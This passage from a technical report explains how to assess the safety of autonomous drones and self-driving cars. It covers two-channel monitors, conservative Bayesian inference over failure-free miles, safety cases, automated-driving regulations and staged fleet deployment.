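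*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) attributes such results to some situations being harder than others. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and two programs each fail in a tenth of the hard ones and in none of the others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 times overall. Even if their failures within the hard situations are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times, which is 100 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. A learned monitor trained on the same recordings as the agent could easily have this problem, because situations missing from the recordings would be hard for both.

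A second program can still help a great deal. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* points out that combining versions considerably improved average reliability in Knight and Leveson's experiment. It is hard to work out how much a second program helps in a particular system. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs cheap to write, though versions written by the same model may well share mistakes.

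### A checker simple enough to verify

The strongest reply to the independence problem is to make the second component so simple that it may have no faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a component "possibly perfect". They describe the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two channels that can each shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, and the assessors required only that it fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The second is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that its design has no faults.

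Let p be the probability that the agent fails on a mission, and r the probability that the checker has any fault that could make it miss a failure. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that a faulty checker misses every failure. An accident then requires the agent to fail on this mission and the checker to be faulty. Whether the checker is faulty doesn't depend on the mission, so a hard mission makes the agent more likely to fail but doesn't make the checker more likely to be faulty. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied if their values are known:

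accident probability ≤ p × r

In practice, assessors must estimate both values, and a misunderstood requirement or a shared sensor could affect both components. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes, which gives approximately C + p × r. In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, p is 1 in 1,000 and r is 1 in 100, for a total of about 2 in 100,000. Reducing p and r to 1 in 10,000 each would make their product negligible, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000.

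This approach replaces an infeasible test with a judgement about the checker, and r expresses how much the assessors doubt it. They should keep some doubt even after a proof. Burns and Littlewood describe a method for calculating message delays on a data network used in cars. Researchers published a proof of the method in 1994, and manufacturers used the method to check the systems in at least 20 million cars. In 2007, other researchers found a flaw that could make the method's results unsafe, though it does not appear to have made messages late in practice.

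The argument applies to a checker that compares a drone's height and speed with a braking formula, but not to a detector of unfamiliar inputs, which everyone expects to miss some.

A runtime monitor must also check the right property. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel over Europe although other tanks still had plenty. A fault had stopped the fuel-control computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarms unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier, probably without many false alarms.

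### Systems with no safe fallback

When a system can't safely stop, its fallback has to keep it operating. An aircraft in flight can't shut down the way a reactor can, and even a car may not be safe when it stops, as the Waymo that halted in a freeway lane showed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. This avoids the immediate danger, but a pilot or controller must still fly the aircraft afterwards.

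A fallback can also avoid one danger but leave the system unable to finish its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work on driving fallbacks focuses on immediate hazards such as collisions. It proposes that the system also check whether each command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission within its remaining budget. For an aircraft, that could mean keeping enough fuel to reach a runway.

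Aircraft designers often provide a second subsystem that can take over when a monitor reports a fault in the first. This works only if the second subsystem can do the job, and switching unnecessarily may be dangerous. Suppose a monitor is meant to limit a drone to one crash per million missions, but false alarms cause an emergency landing on 1% of missions, and one in 1,000 of those landings ends in a crash. False alarms then cause 10 crashes per million missions, ten times the target.

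A false alarm made an emergency worse on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. The Airbus A300 had stalled and was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. Its monitoring software was designed to treat such rates as impossible, so it registered a failed data connection and reset it. The reset blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that this kind of monitor was probably wrong for the system, and that the designers should have considered larger changes, such as a fault-tolerant data connection.

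## Combining test results with other evidence

An assessor rarely has to judge an agent on test results alone. Engineers may have proved part of its behaviour correct, added a simple checker, and repaired failures they found in simulation. This work can shorten the final test because a bad agent is less likely to reach it.

Suppose a company has 200 drone policies, of which 180 never crash and 20 crash on average once in a million landings. If it picks one at random, there is a 90% chance that the policy never crashes. Each of the 20 crash-prone policies has about a 47% chance of completing 750,000 landings without a crash. If the company gave all 200 policies this test, about 189 would pass, and 180 of those (95%) would be policies that never crash. The failure-free trial formula, which doesn't include information about where a policy came from, requires three million landings for 95% confidence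 that the crash rate is below one in a million.

This calculation uses Bayesian inference, which adjusts prior confidence (here 90%) according to how probable the test results would be for a good policy and for a bad one.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Real assessors don't have 200 policies with known crash rates. Standard Bayesian inference requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few could defend such a detailed prior. Many choose a prior that makes the calculation easy, which adds beliefs they don't hold. When a test contains few or no failures, those beliefs can largely determine the result.

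Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets a certain goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in the reliability claim.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. Let g be the developer's goal for the death rate per mile, θ the prior confidence that the car meets it, and p the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles without a death, their main theorem gives

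lowest confidence that the rate is at most p = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The least favourable prior includes only two kinds of car. It assigns probability θ to a car that only just meets the goal, because that car is less likely than a better car to have a clean record. It assigns the remaining probability to a car only just worse than p, because that is the unacceptable car that testing is least likely to expose.

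In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a car 100 times safer. A car at the goal has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car at the human rate has a 47% chance. With 90% prior confidence, the lowest confidence after those miles is 0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47), or 95%. The table applies the theorem to different levels of prior confidence, with the 10% and 90% rows taken from Zhao and colleagues.

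| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Without a prior, RAND calculated a required distance of 275 million miles, almost the same as with 50% prior confidence. Starting at 95% confidence removes the need for any driving, while lowering the prior from 90% to 80% doubles the distance. The choice of prior can therefore change the required distance by a hundred million miles.

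No number of failure-free miles can support a claim stronger than the goal. The assessor has expressed confidence only that the car is at least 100 times safer than people, so a car that meets the goal might be exactly 100 times safer. Claims slightly weaker than the goal are possible but require many miles. To claim that the car is 91 times safer, the company would need about 69 billion failure-free miles with 90% prior confidence in the goal, compared with about 25 billion by the failure-free trial formula.

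A single death sharply raises the number of miles required. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below one per 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. After a death, the least favourable prior places the 90% probability on cars at that limit. A death would be almost impossible for such cars, so it is strong evidence that the car is instead worse than people. With one death, the theorem requires about 1.6 billion miles to show parity, while the ordinary formula requires about 435 million if the company decided beforehand to allow one death.

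This result depends on a limit that is hard to estimate. If the assessor could justify a limit of one death per trillion miles, the required distance would fall to about 920 million miles. In another example, Zhao and colleagues suppose that 43 people have died and the company wants to claim a death rate 20% below the human rate. Conservative inference then requires 79 billion miles, compared with five billion in RAND's analysis.

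### Software updates and new cities

Companies often want to use a record from an earlier version of an agent, as Waymo does when it combines miles driven with many versions of its software. Zhao and colleagues extended the theorem to this case by adding a second belief, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same calculation works when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

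Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor had 90% prior confidence that it met the goal. The table shows how far the new version must drive without a death to support the same claim.

| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice the distance that the old one did. In the least favourable case, the 20% doubt applies entirely to cars whose old version met the goal, so the probability that both versions meet it is only 70%. If engineers repeated their proofs and simulations on the new version and could defend 90% prior confidence in it directly, 69 million miles would be enough.

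Driving the old version further helps only if the assessor has few doubts about the update. At 99% confidence in the update, about 93 million clean miles with the old version would make further driving unnecessary. At 80%, the new version would still need about 167 million miles after a billion clean miles with the old one, and about 660 million after 50 billion. The requirement rises because such a long record makes it likely that the old version was even better than its goal, and the assessor has given no reason to think that the new version is equally good.

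Zhao and colleagues reject an agent's record of improving with every update as grounds for a safety decision, because a falling failure rate doesn't imply that the latest update was an improvement. After a bad update, a reliability growth model will keep predicting improvement until new failures occur. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tests in a simulator and a library of earlier problem cases could support a claim that the new version is no worse. Such tests would have to be extensive to justify 99% confidence in a retrained network.

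### Missing detail in failure records

Conservative inference can still be too optimistic if the records omit important facts. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a simple log may record only that it failed.

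Their assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails in at most about one decision in nine billion. As long as the monitor never fails, it makes no difference that the simple log doesn't record the kind of failure. But if the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor with the simple log calculates that about ten billion more correct decisions will restore the lost confidence. An assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred needs about ten trillion. A fleet of 10,000 cars whose monitors each make ten decisions a second would take about a day to make ten billion decisions and about three years to make ten trillion.

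The gap arises because a good monitor might make nearly all its rare errors in one direction, for instance by intervening needlessly. A good monitor would then almost never miss a danger, so a missed danger would be strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An assessor told only that the monitor failed can't draw that conclusion. The second assessor also has to justify a minimum probability for each kind of failure. If the assessor can't rule out that good monitors never miss a danger, one missed danger reduces the lowest confidence to zero, and no number of correct decisions can restore it.

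When the kind of failure is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest result. Better logs would help more, but the kind of failure isn't always obvious. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, nobody can observe whether the car would have crashed without braking. Analysts have to simulate that case, and the simulator's errors then affect the failure record.

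### When clean results lower confidence

The theorem for cars also assumes that each mile is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt this assumption. It found that without enough prior confidence in the system, a growing record of clean results will eventually lower the assessor's confidence, which makes testing futile.

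For example, suppose an assessor gives a 90% chance that a drone crashes at most once in 10,000 landings, and a 9% chance that it crashes once in 1,000. The remaining 1% is the chance that it never crashes in ordinary weather but nearly always crashes in a rare kind of storm, which has not yet occurred. Under the first possibility, the least favourable case is that the drone crashes exactly once in 10,000 landings.

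After 10,000 clean landings, confidence in the good drone rises to 97%, because the drone that crashes once in 1,000 landings would almost certainly have crashed by then. After 50,000, confidence falls to 38%, because the good drone had only a 0.7% chance of landing that many times without a crash, while the storm-prone drone was certain to do so if no storm came.

An assessor can sensibly conclude from such a record that the drone is better than its goal, but only if they had some defensible confidence in that possibility before the test. Salako and Zhao also describe cases where a record with a few failures gives more confidence than one with none. For example, a few isolated failures may be evidence that failures don't come in clusters.

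### Safety cases

Conservative inference combines a few numbers, but an assessor must also judge whether they are relevant to the claim. Engineers set out that reasoning in a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

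Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems with learned components, in work sponsored by the UK's defence research laboratory. The templates have three main elements. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the drone is adequately safe to land at this depot". Evidence is factual material, such as a test record. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

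The top claim is usually too vague to test, so engineers make it more precise and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Every division needs its own justification. If engineers divide a claim by weather, for instance, they have to show that their categories include all the weather the drone will fly in.

Bloomfield and colleagues also record doubts, which they call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a crash in conditions engineers had declared safe. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as tests that covered too few situations. Engineers answer each doubt with new evidence or a changed argument, or record it as a remaining weakness.

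Suppose a company claims that its drone crashes on at most one landing in a million. It first defines what counts as a crash and a landing, then divides landings into three groups. A proof covers one group, so the company splits the permitted crashes equally between the other two.

| Landings | Share of use | Highest crash probability allowed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed conditions, wind up to 15 metres per second | about 99.5% | 0 | A proof |
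| Listed conditions, stronger wind | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 600 clean landings in strong wind |
| Conditions missing from the list | 0.5% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 clean landings in such conditions |

The company can gather the evidence it needs for strong wind in a few weeks by flying on stormy days. Its claim about unlisted conditions is much harder to support. The drone meets such conditions on one landing in 200, so collecting 30,000 examples would take about six million ordinary landings, twice as many as a direct test of the original claim would need. Dividing the claim makes the strong-wind test much shorter but provides no evidence about unlisted conditions.

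The company could add a detector that diverts the drone from unfamiliar landing sites, but it would then need evidence that the detector recognises them. A reviewer might also doubt the proof's assumption that the wind measurements are accurate, because the weather station may be on the sheltered side of a hill. If the company has 95% confidence in each of the two test-based claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%.

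### What standards and vehicle rules require

Most current standards and rules for self-driving vehicles require an argument about rare situations rather than one fixed test. UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so developers can't assume that a person will take over when the vehicle meets something unfamiliar. The third edition, from March 2023, is the latest in UL's catalogue.

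ISO 26262, the basic safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with faults such as a broken sensor. A drone that never encountered a glass roof in training can crash into one without any such fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers the equivalent problem in cars, with guidance on avoiding unreasonable risk from an incomplete specification or inadequate performance. A revision, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), was still a working draft in July 2026, so the 2022 edition still applies. According to Salako and Muhammad, a 2024 document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI and gives guidance on building safety arguments for it.

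The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define critical scenarios to include "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", and give low sunlight that dazzles a camera as an example of a difficult environment. Manufacturers must document that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios, and authorities assess the results, including those from simulators. The regulation is in force, and its current consolidated version dates from March 2026.

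The regulation's original text defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Under this definition, a vehicle could have a new kind of rare, severe crash and still be acceptable if it prevented enough ordinary ones. That may well be the right policy for saving lives, but it means approval wouldn't show that the vehicle handles every rare situation as well as a person would.

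In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that their virtual tests are credible, and monitor vehicles after release. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, adds that manufacturers must provide a safety case showing the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulators would check that the manufacturer's scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions".

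There are two versions of the rules. One is a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. United Nations (2026) notified governments of this regulation, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it was not yet in force in early December. The other is a non-binding model that countries such as the United States and China can adopt through their own laws. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, requested public comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, and China plans more detailed national requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

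According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". This flexibility makes sense for learned agents, because a developer could train an agent to pass a fixed list of tests. But it leaves manufacturers and authorities to decide which conditions are reasonably foreseeable, and a vehicle can encounter conditions that neither foresaw. The comparison with a careful driver is also hard to check, because nobody knows how often careful drivers crash.

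### Whether anyone can defend a prior for a learned agent

The main objection to these methods is that no track record supports prior confidence in a learned agent. Zhao and colleagues say that such confidence should start from the share of earlier systems that passed similar checks and turned out to be safe after long use. Engineers can work this out for some traditional protection systems, but they have much less experience with learned agents, and the methods for training and checking these agents change every few years.

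A rough estimate from the formula for failure-free trials is that 29 earlier systems would all have to meet their goal to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of such systems do. To show that just one of them was 100 times safer than human drivers, its fleet would have to drive about 27 billion miles without a death. Waymo's driverless cars have driven about 1% of that distance.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025), who helped develop the conservative method, accepts that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. He recalls that he and Bev Littlewood argued similarly in 1993 that an airliner's limited flying before certification added almost nothing to any prior confidence that it would have fewer than one accident in a billion hours. For example, 1,000 hours without a failure are only 0.01% more likely for a system that fails once in a billion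 hours than for one that fails once in ten million. Strigini and Littlewood also thought the other evidence offered for such claims was too weak to make the claims plausible.

Zhao and colleagues respond by basing prior confidence on a simple safety subsystem rather than the learned part, because engineers have long experience verifying small programs. This works well for dangers that the subsystem can detect and stop in time, but not for dangers that both parts miss because they share a camera.

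Assessors can also ask experts for their judgement. Salako and Muhammad point to formal procedures, used by nuclear engineers where data were scarce, that make such judgements more transparent and less prone to bias. If experts disagree on prior confidence, the assessor can repeat the calculation with each value. For self-driving cars, the required distance rises from 69 to 476 million miles as prior confidence falls from 90% to 10%. Careful questioning can show how much experts disagree, but it can't replace the missing data.

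### Staged deployment and monitoring in use

Another reply is to build the agent's track record gradually. In staged deployment, a company releases a small fleet and expands it only while the results remain good. Salako and Muhammad describe a version by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini called confidence bootstrapping, which uses past safe operation to calculate a lower bound on the chance that the next stage will also be free of failures.

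*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for that chance. Suppose again that the assessor has 90% prior confidence that a car is 100 times safer than people. Before the first mile, the lowest chance of a stage without deaths is about 90%, because the remaining 10% allows for an extremely dangerous car. After any number of miles without a death, if that number is well below nine billion, the chance of driving the same distance again without a death is at least about 97%. If the next stage is nine times as long as all the driving so far, that minimum falls to about 93%. A company that doubles its total distance at each stage therefore takes less risk per stage than one that increases it tenfold.

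Expanding gradually by doubling can limit the harm from an unsafe car, though it doesn't make the car any safer. Suppose a car is ten times as deadly as human drivers. If a company immediately released enough of them to drive a billion miles a year, they would kill about 109 people in the first year. With gradual expansion, there is a 97% chance that the first death would occur within 32 million miles. The benefit depends on the company stopping to investigate that death rather than attributing it to bad luck.

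Monitoring a fleet in use can detect some problems before anyone dies. At Waymo's pace of 51 million miles per quarter, a fleet with the human death rate would average one death every five and a half months. Serious injuries and deaths together would occur about every nine days at the human rate in Waymo's data, so a company could notice a general decline in driving quality fairly soon. Injury counts would not give early warning of a rare failure that usually kills and seldom causes minor injuries.

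Companies that test cars with a human supervisor can also count how often the supervisor takes over. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating this count as a measure of safety. Supervisors sometimes intervene unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger that passes without harm. As the car improves, they may also trust it more and pay less attention, so takeovers can become rarer even if dangerous situations remain as common. Engineers can still study individual takeovers to find faults.

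Staged deployment also makes the public part of the test. Strigini raises the ethical question of shifting risk between present and future road users, since faster adoption might save more lives later if the cars turn out to be safer. He also distinguishes judging a fleet after years of use from approving a new type. Most types of large airliner have had low accident rates, but a regulator has to decide in advance whether a new type will be one of the few that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.
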